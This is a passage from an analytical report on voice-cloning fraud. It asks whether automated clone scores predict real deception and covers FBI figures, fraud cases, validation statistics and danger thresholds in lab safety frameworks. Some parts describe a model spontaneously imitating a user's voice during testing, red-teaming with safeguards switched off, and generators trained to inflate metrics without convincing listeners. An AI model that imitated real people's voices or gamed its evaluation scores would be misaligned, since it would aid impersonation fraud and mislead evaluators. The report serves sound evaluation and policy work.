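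This similarity is between the speaker and the listener, whereas SIM compares a clone with the person it imitates. A clone of a woman's brother could have a very high SIM and sound nothing like her. The television and crowdfunding results may also reflect other traits that similar-sounding people share, such as sex or regional background. The university's article extends the finding to voices that sound like people we know and trust, but most of the evidence it describes concerns resemblance to the listener or to an average voice. Hyun's work gives some reason to think that a voice can change what people do with their money, but it doesn't show that people lose more money to a closer clone.

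The staged calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* used clones of people the participants knew, but they can't isolate the effect of the voice. None of these experiments both varied the quality of a clone and recorded who complied. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to hear a real colleague, a close clone or a poor clone make the same harmless request, with the consent of the organisation and the person imitated. They couldn't warn the listeners beforehand, which makes such a study ethically difficult. The university's ethics board halted Tu's calls for about 12 hours because of complaints, then let them continue.

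### What the official figures count

The FBI reported AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses across all complaints reached $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Complaints involving AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

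Voice cloning accounts for an unknown share of the AI-related losses. HSToday lists fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos alongside cloned voices. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including calls from a supposed boss or relative. Losses from voice cloning could exceed that amount, because some investment scams may have used cloned voices too.

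SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI said the figure could be too low. Many victims never report a fraud, and others don't realise a voice was synthetic. But the FBI counts complaints that refer to AI, so the figure can also include losses from victims who mistook a human impersonator for AI. As people hear more about voice cloning, more victims will mention it in their complaints, and the count could rise even if fraudsters' methods stay the same.

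*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimates that scams took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025 and found that 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. If that share applied equally to all 15 million victims, about 1.8 million of them would have encountered AI, roughly eighty times the number of complaints to the FBI. The comparison is rough, because the survey and the FBI don't cover the same offences and victims can be wrong about AI just as easily in either. But since the count can vary this much with the method, we can't use it to tell whether a new generator has made clones more dangerous.

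International figures are weaker still. INTERPOL cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate of $442 billion in global losses from fraud and scams. As quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, INTERPOL calls this "one estimate" and warns of significant under-reporting. The figure covers all kinds of fraud and doesn't separate out cases involving AI.

INTERPOL's assessment also describes AI-enhanced fraud as 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). This figure doesn't isolate the effect of better imitations, because AI can also write messages, find targets and run many conversations at once. Skilled criminal groups may also have adopted AI sooner than unskilled ones, in which case their profits would have been higher anyway. The assessment mentions fraudsters in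 the Asia-Pacific region who imitated executives in live phone calls to get transfers approved, which shows that the threat is real but not how often such calls succeed.

### Three cases

In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Arshad recounts that the worker suspected phishing at first. The worker dropped those doubts because the other people on the call looked and sounded like familiar colleagues, though they were all fake too.

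The account comes from the Hong Kong police, so it is good evidence that synthetic media contributed to the loss. But there is no published measurement of how closely the fakes resembled the real people. It would also be hard to decide what to measure, because each face and voice made the others more believable. A mediocre imitation of the finance chief might have succeeded alongside the others but failed on a one-to-one call. A similarity score for a single clip doesn't account for this effect.

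In the largest of the three cases, US prosecutors charged three men in November 2026 with defrauding companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The losses were $129 million according to the title of the Justice Department's statement, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The accusations are unproven, and the United States is still seeking the men's extradition.

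The Associated Press article *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method, based on court documents. An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, then a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee then spoke to a supposed lawyer from a major firm, who gave payment instructions.

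Similarity could matter in the call from the chief executive, whom the employee might know, but it matters much less for the lawyer, whose voice the employee has probably never heard. A fraudster with the right manner could play the lawyer without AI. Press accounts differ on how much AI the group used for that role. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the men used it to look and sound like the lawyers, while the Associated Press emphasises one defendant's handwritten script.

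Prosecutors allege that the group used synthetic voices and faces, but nobody seems to have published a measure of how good the fakes were. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' statement doesn't name the tools. Without the tools or the recordings, outside researchers can't score the clones.

The case gives a rare hint about failed attempts. According to the Associated Press, the indictment describes thousands of targeted companies. Greig lists the losses of six victims, from $2.6 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.5 million at a British technology company, for a total of about $31.8 million. At their average loss of $5.3 million, about 24 victims would account for $129 million. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about one target in 80 paid. The share could be higher if many other victims lost less than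 these six. Most attempts apparently failed, but only failures in which a company doubted the voice would be evidence about clone quality, and the public record doesn't separate those from cases in which the company ignored an email or stopped a payment.

In the third case, from May 2026, a mother in Martinez, California, wired $5,400 to Mexico. Arshad reports that a man told her a cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He kept the mother following instructions for five hours while her daughter was at work.

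The main evidence for a clone in this case is that the mother recognised the voice. The police are still investigating. Callers staged fake kidnappings before voice cloning existed, and a frightened parent may mistake a stranger's sobbing for her own child's. If the voice was a clone, it had to convince her for only a few seconds, and she had no chance to question it. The rest of the pressure on her came from the man's threats.

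Arshad's article also mentions a test by the security company McAfee, in which a three-second recording was enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. That number doesn't explain the mother's loss, because nobody has reported a match score for the recording she heard. An 85% match in a laboratory also doesn't mean that 85% of parents would believe the voice, let alone pay.

### The records that would answer the question

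No public dataset seems to link a similarity, naturalness or detector score to the outcome of real fraud attempts. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, comes closest. It draws on 569 incidents from sources including the FBI's complaint centre and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, along with 1,067 reports collected directly from people in the United States, and sorts the harms into 82 specific risks. These reports help show how people use synthetic voices to cause harm, including harm that involves no payment, but they can't show whether better clones cause more of it.

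A list of successful frauds can't show whether better clones succeed more often, even if it includes similarity scores, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 calls with excellent clones, of which 2% succeed, and 9,000 with poor clones, of which 1% succeed. Police files would contain 20 frauds with excellent clones and 90 with poor ones. An analyst who saw only those files might conclude that clone quality hardly matters, or even that poor clones are more dangerous, although an excellent clone doubles the chance of success.

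A useful dataset would follow each attempt through the whole chain, whether it succeeded or not.

| Step | Record needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and answer | Every attempted call, including those that nobody answered | Phone companies, company switchboards |
| Belief | The audio as the person heard it, proof of whether it was synthetic, and an early interview about who the person thought was calling | Call centres, investigators |
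| Compliance | What the caller asked for and what the person did | Employers, banks |
| Payment | Whether someone stopped or recovered the money, and the final loss | Banks |

Researchers would also need a genuine recording of the imitated person to calculate similarity. They would need to know what story the caller told, what caller ID appeared, whether any emails came first, and whether the listener and the imitated person knew each other. Organised groups may have both better clones and better stories, so without those details researchers could attribute a fraud's success to voice similarity when the story was what persuaded the listener.

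Bank call centres are probably the most practical place to start. Many already record their calls, and a bank can match a recording to what happened in the account. An investigator could score the recordings of confirmed impostors without staging a fraud. But detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 2% would take about 2,300 attempts with each quality of clone, and more if the same group made many of the calls.

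Such records would show how well clones deceive trained staff who speak to strangers all day, and parents might respond very differently. The records would also omit some failed frauds. Customers who lose money usually complain, which leads the bank back to the recording. But an impostor who hangs up after an awkward question may leave nothing to investigate, so the bank would have to check a random sample of ordinary calls to estimate how many attempts it had missed.

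## Testing whether a score can stand in for deception

A score can stand in for listeners only if it matches their judgments of the generators an evaluator has to assess now. Good results on older or weaker generators are poor evidence that it will. On eleven recent cloning systems, predicted naturalness was almost unrelated to listeners' ratings, and similarity was moderately related to them. Even a score that closely matches listeners' judgments can stop doing so for a new generator, especially if its developers trained it using the score.

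To validate a score, an evaluator defines what counts as being fooled, chooses the generators, and has listeners judge the same clips that the software scores. The evaluator then measures how well the scores agree with the listeners' judgments, both for single clips and for whole generators, and compares that agreement with the best possible. Finally, the evaluator checks what a given score means for real and for synthetic speech, and repeats the test on generators not used in the earlier steps.

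### The outcome, the generators and the clips

The evaluator should choose the outcome before seeing any results. Testing four scores against three outcomes gives twelve correlations. If none of the scores predicted any outcome and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The score also needs a standard definition. Yang and colleagues point out that some developers compare a clone with the original reference recording, while others compare it with a copy of the reference rebuilt by software. The developers of the cloning system VALL-E left the reference out of the clip they scored, but the developers of VALL-E 2 included it. Including it raises the score because the person's real voice is then partly compared with itself.

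The generators should include the strongest available, because evaluators most need to judge those. Each should clone the same people saying the same sentences. Otherwise, a generator given easier voices could do better on both the score and the listening test. If listeners hear the clips over a phone line, the software should score the phone-line versions.

### Agreement on clips and on averages

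Averaging can make a score look far more informative than it is. Suppose that differences between generators account for a fifth of the variation in a score and a fifth of the variation in clips' fooling rates, and that the score tracks those differences perfectly. The other four-fifths is variation among clips from the same generator, where the score is no better than chance. Across single clips, the correlation is 0.2. Averaging 100 clips per generator divides the variation within generators by 100, so the correlation between averages is

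0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 0.96

Someone who saw only the 0.96 might use the score to find a generator's most convincing clips, but it is useless for that. The evaluator should therefore also report a third figure, the correlation among clips from the same generator.

### The noise ceiling

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) expresses the noise ceiling as the correlation a perfect predictor would have with listeners' ratings. The square of that correlation estimates the correlation between the ratings and those from a repeat of the same test. VIPBench's ceiling of 70.5% is a squared correlation of this kind, so the highest correlation any score could have had there is √0.705, or 0.84.

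The limit depends heavily on the number of listeners per clip. Suppose that clips' true fooling rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The variance of the true rates is 0.15² = 0.0225. With n listeners per clip, chance adds a variance of about 0.2275/n, and the highest possible correlation is

√[0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2275/n)]

The highest correlation a score can reach is 0.58 with five listeners per clip and 0.81 with twenty. A score with a correlation of 0.50 in the smaller test therefore performs well, and would reach about 0.71 in the larger one.

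When an evaluator estimates the ceiling by correlating the results from random halves of the listeners, as in VIPBench, each half is smaller than the full panel, so the result needs the Spearman–Brown correction. If R is the reliability, meaning the expected correlation between repeats, then k times as many listeners would give

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

k is 2 for the halves. The formula also helps explain a difference in VIPBench. Tang and Groh report a reliability of 0.87 for pairs of different real recordings of one person, but 0.58 for pairs with a clone of that person. The real pairs had about 40 judgments each and the clone pairs about 10. With four times as many judgments, the clone pairs' reliability would be about 0.85, so listeners probably agreed about clones nearly as well as about real voices.

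A low ceiling can excuse a low correlation, but it isn't evidence that the score works. It means that the test needs more listeners.

### Wide ranges and saturated scores

A score looks better when the generators in the test differ greatly in quality. Suppose that its correlation with fooling rates is r across a wide range of generators. If a new set has only a fraction u of the original spread in scores, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the correlation becomes

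r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.57 when the spread is cut to a third of its original size, and to 0.20 when it is cut to a tenth. The score is as accurate as before, but the differences it measures are now small compared with its errors. Correlations in the 2020 voice-conversion contest were high partly because the entries varied so widely.

Saturation is the extreme case, in which nearly all systems score near the top. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, found it in eleven open-source cloning systems. On Chinese speech, the systems' similarity scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, or 1.5 without the weakest system, CosyVoice. For each system, trained listeners rated clones of 100 speakers for naturalness and for consistency with the speaker's real voice. Each clip received five or six ratings. The table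 shows how well the scores ranked the systems, first with ordinary clones and then with a repeated procedure that Shen and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Score | Listeners' rating | Rank correlation, ordinary clones | Rank correlation, scores averaged over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (SIM) | Speaker consistency | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| UTMOSv2 | Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| DNSMOS | Naturalness | 0.09 | 0.25 |

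The similarity result depends partly on CosyVoice, which came last with both the software and the listeners. Without it, the 0.68 falls to about 0.58.

The listeners' ratings were also close together. Six of the eleven systems averaged between 4.04 and 4.11 for naturalness, and with 100 clips each, their order may be mostly chance. So the predictors' poor results don't prove that they missed differences people could hear. Shen and colleagues also excluded about 1.2% of the ratings, partly based on how far they differed from the automated scores. So few exclusions can't have changed much, but a validation study shouldn't exclude ratings on that basis, because it removes evidence against the scores.

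Their remedy was to use each clone as the reference recording for the next one, ten times. Errors build up, as in a photocopy of a photocopy, and better systems deteriorate more slowly. By the tenth round, system-level correlations exceeded 0.8 for every score. But these correlations compare tenth-round scores with ratings of tenth-round speech, whose average naturalness ranged from 1.31 to 3.79. The repetition had restored a wide range of quality, which raises correlations. The clones had also stopped sounding like the original speakers, and even the best system averaged 1.98 out of 5 for speaker consistency.

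An impostor would use first-round speech, so the last column of the table is more relevant. It compares scores averaged over all ten rounds with listeners' ratings of the first round. UTMOSv2 improved from 0.12 to 0.46, but with eleven systems even 0.46 could easily be due to chance.

The procedure mainly measures how well a system clones its own output. When Shen and colleagues gave one system, F5-TTS, a better system's sixth-round clones as references, its scores jumped immediately, then declined again. Listeners ranked F5-TTS fourth of the eleven systems for naturalness in the first round and tenth in the last. Across all the systems, the rank correlation between first-round and tenth-round naturalness, based on the published ratings, is only 0.41. Even a perfect measure of naturalness after ten rounds would therefore be a weak guide to how natural an ordinary first-round clone sounds.

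### Calibration and unfamiliar generators

A score can rank clips correctly and still predict the wrong fooling rates. If the curve an evaluator uses to convert scores into fooling rates is 15 percentage points too high for every clone, the correlation between predicted and actual rates is the same as it would be without the error. To find such errors, the evaluator has to group clips by score and compare the predicted rate with the actual rate in each group.

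This check has to treat real and synthetic speech separately. Suppose that, among pairs scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, listeners answer "same person" for 80% of real pairs and 50% of pairs with a clone. With equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 65%, which is wrong for both kinds of pair. Tang and Groh recommend separate reporting because their curves for real voices didn't hold for synthetic ones.

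The final retest should leave out whole generators. Clips from one generator tend to share its flaws, so leaving out random clips makes the test too easy. Tang and Groh left out speakers when fitting their curves, but all the clones in their main dataset came from one company's system, so their main results show how well scores work on new voices but not on new generators. An evaluator with ten generators can fit the curve on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each has been left out once. Fitting on older generators and predicting the newest is a harder test, and closer to how an evaluator would use the score.

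### A test from medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as whether a tumour has disappeared, in place of survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued that a surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict that patient's risk.

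For voice clones, the generator takes the place of the treatment, the score takes the place of the surrogate, and being fooled is the true outcome:

P(fooled | score, generator) = P(fooled | score)

If a score can stand in for deception, clips with the same score should be equally likely to fool listeners, whichever generator made them. The score must also predict how likely a clip is to fool listeners. Otherwise, a useless score could pass the test whenever the generators were equally convincing.

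Suppose a new generator raises average similarity from 0.60 to 0.75 only by copying the hiss of the reference recording, and listeners still accept 55% of its clips as real. If listeners accepted 80% of the clips from older generators that scored 0.75, the score fails the criterion for standing in for deception, because copying the hiss raised it without making the clips more believable.

In an invented trial, two systems use the same cloned voice, with a similarity score of 0.62. One plays a fixed message, and 4% of people comply with the request. The other holds a live conversation, and 12% comply. Similarity can't account for any of this difference, because it is the same for both systems. It might still be an adequate surrogate for whether people recognise the voice, but it isn't one for compliance. A better verification model would not help, since the difference comes from the conversation.

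Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe a surrogate that became less reliable over time. In ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. The researchers suggest that new kinds of drugs and more treatment options after progression can weaken such a relationship.

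Correlation between individuals isn't enough to show that one measure can stand in for another either. Buyse and colleagues report that breast cancer patients whose tumours disappeared before surgery had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, treatments' effects on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whatever the treatment.

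Some voices may be so easy to clone that clips from any generator score high on similarity and listeners often accept them as real. Similarity and acceptance would then correlate across clips even if generators with higher scores were no more convincing. Evaluators can address this by comparing generators on the same speakers and checking whether acceptance changes with similarity for each speaker.

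Prentice's criterion is hard to prove, because finding no difference between generators at a given score may just mean that the test was too small. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols*, a guideline known as SPIRIT-Surrogate, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a more practical alternative, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let researchers conclude that the true outcome has improved too. For saturated similarity scores, this threshold could be larger than any difference between current systems.

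Medical assessors also consider how uncertain a correlation is. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* applies the standard of IQWiG, a German health-assessment institute, which counts a correlation as high only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.90 would meet this standard only if it were based on about 86 or more generators.

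### When developers train on the score

Developers of systems other than Qwen-Audio and ZONOS3-Mini also use similarity as a training reward. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes rewards for speaker similarity, DNSMOS and accurate transcription by a speech recogniser. In *SwanVoice* (2026), similarity makes up half of the reward. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training separate models on word accuracy, similarity or DNSMOS, and each reward improved the score it was based on. Such a gain may be real, but we can't tell from the score used as the reward whether listeners notice any improvement.

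The danger is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with noise-removal software. They trained a model only to raise PESQ, which estimates a MOS by comparing processed speech with a clean original. The model scored 3.82, compared with 2.78 for the same design with ordinary training and 1.97 for the noisy recordings. Ten audio experts rated its output worst, below the untreated recordings, probably because it added high-pitched sounds that did not lower its PESQ score. Adding only a click to the start of each noisy recording also raised their average score to 3.46.

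Developers usually combine such a reward with other training goals, which limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a noise-removal model trained with no PESQ reward, a moderate one and a strong one. Their average PESQ scores were 2.91, 3.56 and 3.73, respectively. But when twelve audio experts chose between pairs of clips, their preferences ran in the opposite order. The published preference strengths imply that experts would choose the version with no PESQ reward over the moderate one about 59% of the time and over the strong one about 85% of the time. The no-reward and moderate versions were close on recordings like the training data but further apart on unfamiliar recordings.

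Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found a similar problem in a speech generator. Twenty-seven people compared clips of Korean call-centre speech and chose the clip with more natural pitch and rhythm. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.9% | 1150 |
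| Rewards based on accurate transcription | 2.2% | 754 |
| The same, plus a similarity reward | 42.6% | 879 |
| Two rounds of training on people's choices | 3.6% | 1190 |

The transcription rewards produced clear but monotonous speech. Adding the similarity reward raised similarity scores, but the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence. The base model's Elo rating was 271 points higher than this version's, so listeners would be expected to prefer the base model about 83% of the time. The listeners judged pitch and rhythm, though, so the clones may still have sounded more like the target speaker. The similarity version did better than the one with transcription rewards alone, so the similarity reward wasn't the only cause of the low rating.

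If a developer trains a new generator on a similarity score, a curve fitted to earlier generators may overestimate how often people accept the new generator's clips. Evaluators should therefore ask which scores the developer used in training. A rule that restricts generators with high similarity scores would instead give developers a reason to lower the score, which they could try to do without making the voices any less convincing.

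### A worked example

The ten generators in this table are invented. Each cloned the same speakers, and listeners judged whether each clone and a real recording came from the same person. They answered "same" for 85% of pairs of real recordings from one person and 10% of pairs from different people. In this example, a generator counts as dangerous if listeners answered "same" for at least half of its clones.

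| Generator | Average similarity | Clones accepted | Developer trained on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 12% | No |
| B | 0.30 | 18% | No |
| C | 0.42 | 30% | No |
| D | 0.55 | 38% | No |
| E | 0.62 | 64% | No |
| F | 0.66 | 40% | Yes |
| G | 0.68 | 70% | No |
| H | 0.71 | 42% | Yes |
| I | 0.73 | 72% | No |
| J | 0.76 | 44% | Yes |

The correlation across all ten generators is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The four weakest generators account for most of this correlation. Among the six with the highest scores, it is −0.18.

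The best-fitting straight line reaches 50% acceptance at a similarity of 0.645. As a cutoff, that flags F, G, H, I and J. It correctly flags G and I but misses E, a dangerous generator that listeners accept 64% of the time. It also flags F, H and J, which count as harmless under the 50% rule. ("Harmless" is generous, since listeners accept at least 40% of their clones and may accept some individual clones almost every time.)

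Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Lowering it to 0.62 catches E but still flags the three harmless generators. Raising it to 0.75 flags only J, which is harmless, and misses all three dangerous generators. Where to set it depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Training on the score, shown in the last column, explains the failure. Among the six highest-scoring generators, the three trained on the score have a higher average similarity than the other three (0.71 against 0.68), but listeners accept 42% of their clones, compared with 69% for the others. Knowing how a generator was trained therefore helps predict acceptance even when the score is known, which violates Prentice's criterion.

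An evaluator who had tested only the other seven generators would have found a correlation of 0.97. The line fitted to those seven reaches 50% acceptance at a score of 0.554, a cutoff that classifies all seven correctly. But the line predicts acceptance rates of 63%, 69% and 75% for F, H and J, whose actual rates are 40%, 42% and 44%. The evaluator would have found this error only by testing the line on generators left out of the fit.

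## Setting a danger threshold

An automated score is not enough to decide whether a voice generator is too dangerous to release. Evaluators can use a validated similarity score to identify systems whose clones are plainly poor, then test the rest on listeners. How strict the listener test should be depends on how harmful it would be to pass a dangerous system or fail a safe one. If a system's clones fool too many listeners, the right response depends on who will be able to use the generator and how. Public products already make clones that many listeners accept as real, so a threshold set today mostly determines which safeguards a new product needs.

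### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, lists fraud through impersonation among the risks of voice generation. OpenAI's main safeguard was to allow only preset voices made with actors. A separate classifier checks the model's speech as it is generated and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of the English clips it flagged were deviations.

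Those figures measure a safeguard and don't show how convincing a clone the model could make without it. The model evidently had some ability to clone, because during testing it rarely but spontaneously began imitating the user's voice. An evaluator needs to test the ability and the safeguard separately, because the safeguard can change while the ability stays the same. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's Custom Voices for companies that build voice apps. A check that allows only preset voices can't be used unchanged in a product that offers custom ones.

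OpenAI tested people's reactions to a different voice risk, political persuasion. Its study of more than 3,800 participants in the United States compared the model's audio clips and live conversations with those of humans. The model's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. The voice version was low risk by the thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. An impersonation test could also use a human baseline and set its threshold before anyone sees the results.

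OpenAI has since stopped setting thresholds for persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the most severe risks, sets them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be included, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that the company might now treat persuasion as a societal or regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

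Voice-cloning fraud would probably fail the same criteria. The FBI's $893 million for all AI-related losses in 2025 is less than half of one percent of $200 billion, and under-reporting could not easily explain so large a gap. The fraud isn't wholly new either, since the theft from the British energy company dates from 2019. A system that made thousands of fraudulent calls cheaply might still count as new because of its scale. Leaving voice cloning out is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but the policy then has no threshold for a harm that can cost a family its savings.

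The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Testers switched off the system-level safeguards and tried to make the models misbehave, in categories that included impersonation and scams. OpenAI describes voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default" and concentrated its fixes elsewhere, but it gives no figures for how closely the models can imitate anyone. The phrase could mean that the models couldn't imitate people or that they refused to, and only in the second case could someone get around the refusal. The formal risk decision covers only the three categories in the framework.

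A threshold can describe what a model can do to real systems instead of setting a score, with test results as evidence. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity takes this form. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A voice threshold could take the same form, for example "people who know the speaker accept the clone over the phone about as often as they accept a real recording". OpenAI's categories may change, because the company was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

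### A benchmark with scam scripts and no victims

Researchers who test cloning ability directly mostly rely on automated scores. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open-source cloning systems under difficult conditions, such as noisy reference recordings and compressed audio. In one part of the benchmark, the systems read transcripts of real robocalls in the voices of ten speakers from a public speech collection. Software scored the recordings and nobody received a call, so this part did not test fraud.

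The table covers eight of the systems. The first three columns come from ordinary sentences in the same speech collection. "Accepted" is the share of clones that a speaker-verification model accepted as the target speaker, and the naturalness score comes from UTMOS. The last column is the median EER of nine detectors (higher means harder to detect).

| System | Similarity | Predicted MOS | Accepted | Detector EER |
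|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.58 | 4.21 | 100% | 34.0% |
| IndexTTS | 0.57 | 4.05 | 99% | 15.3% |
| F5-TTS | 0.54 | 4.09 | 98% | 12.3% |
| Spark-TTS | 0.53 | 3.89 | 88% | 36.3% |
| FishSpeech | 0.43 | 4.27 | 92% | 8.0% |
| PlayDiffusion | 0.43 | 4.19 | 93% | 1.3% |
| OZSpeech | 0.25 | 3.22 | 50% | 0.7% |
| StyleTTS2 | 0.24 | 4.32 | 43% | 11.7% |

CosyVoice 2's 100% acceptance rate means that nearly every clone scored above the verification model's cutoff, which seems to be low. StyleTTS2's clones averaged only 0.24 for similarity, yet 43% were accepted, so the cutoff is probably near 0.25. The acceptance rate would matter to a company whose voice login used this model and cutoff. It is weak evidence of whether the clones would fool people, who in VIPBench rejected many clones that verification software matched to the right speaker.

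The naturalness scores would mislead an evaluator in another way. StyleTTS2 has the highest predicted MOS of the eight systems and the lowest similarity. In Varadhan and colleagues' fooling-rate study, listeners took it for human much less often than they did real speech. Jin and colleagues also asked people to rate a small sample of clips. Their ratings averaged 4.67, compared with 4.33 from the software, but were so uniformly high that the researchers warn against using them to confirm small differences between good systems.

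The detector results rank Spark-TTS as the most dangerous system in the table and PlayDiffusion as among the safest, but the verification model accepted PlayDiffusion's clones more often than Spark-TTS's. Jin and colleagues point out that the detector results don't measure how real the speech sounds to people. Two-thirds of the clones in that test used scam scripts, while the real speakers read only ordinary sentences, so a detector may have responded to differences in the material.

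None of the columns measures how the speech is delivered. When the researchers had Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, judge whether the emotion in the voice suited the words, the systems did worse on scam scripts than on ordinary sentences. A listener might well notice that a supposedly desperate caller sounds calm, even if similarity and predicted MOS are high.

The benchmark does show that StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech imitate particular speakers much less well than CosyVoice 2 does. The gap is too large to come from small quirks of the verification model, and an automated score is enough to establish a difference of that size.

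### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed score, such as a similarity of 0.60. Yang and colleagues say automated scores are valued because they scale easily and anyone can reproduce them, while a listening test needs many people and controlled conditions. OpenAI similarly justifies automated testing in general by saying that it now releases models too often to rely on slow studies alone. Some evaluators would go further and argue that developers can use only easy, repeatable scores at every release, and that running a mediocre test each time protects people better than running an excellent one once.

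That argument is right about small, frequent updates. But the same score can mean different things, depending on the verification model and whether the developer trained on that model. Yang and colleagues add that once similarity passes a certain level, further gains make little audible difference. A high cutoff would therefore separate systems that sound equally convincing.

Parity with real recordings is a more meaningful standard. Listeners judge clones and real recordings of the same people under the same conditions, and the generator crosses the threshold if they accept both about equally often. The score no longer depends on software, and the comparison with real recordings adjusts for suspicious listeners and difficult audio. The main weakness is that an impostor can succeed without parity. Listeners in VIPBench accepted 59% of clones and 69% of real recordings, so the clones convinced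 people more often than not despite falling short of parity.

A compliance trial, like Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment in which participants played secretaries, would come closest to measuring the harm because it records what people do. But the result depends on the whole situation, not just the generator. Disclosure in that experiment ranged from 77% to 33% depending on the warnings, so a 50% threshold would have classified the same system as dangerous in some conditions and safe in others. Comparing the AI caller with a human who makes the same request, as OpenAI did for persuasion, would remove some of that dependence, but such trials would still be too slow for most releases.

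The last design counts only the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. This is appealing because withholding a generator achieves little if an equally good one is free to download. Its weakness is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a rule applies only when a new generator's acceptance rate is at least five points above that of the best public tool. Ten releases in a row could each improve on the last by three points and never trigger the rule, although acceptance would have risen by 30 points. A baseline with a fixed date avoids this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. For voice cloning, though, almost every good current system would probably count as a large addition to the tools of 2021, so that baseline would not help to tell them apart. An evaluator can report comparisons with both baselines to show how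 far the technology has come since the fixed date and how much the new release adds to current tools.

Without public data linking fraud losses to particular generators, the comparison has to use listener tests on the new generator and the best available one.

### A staged rule

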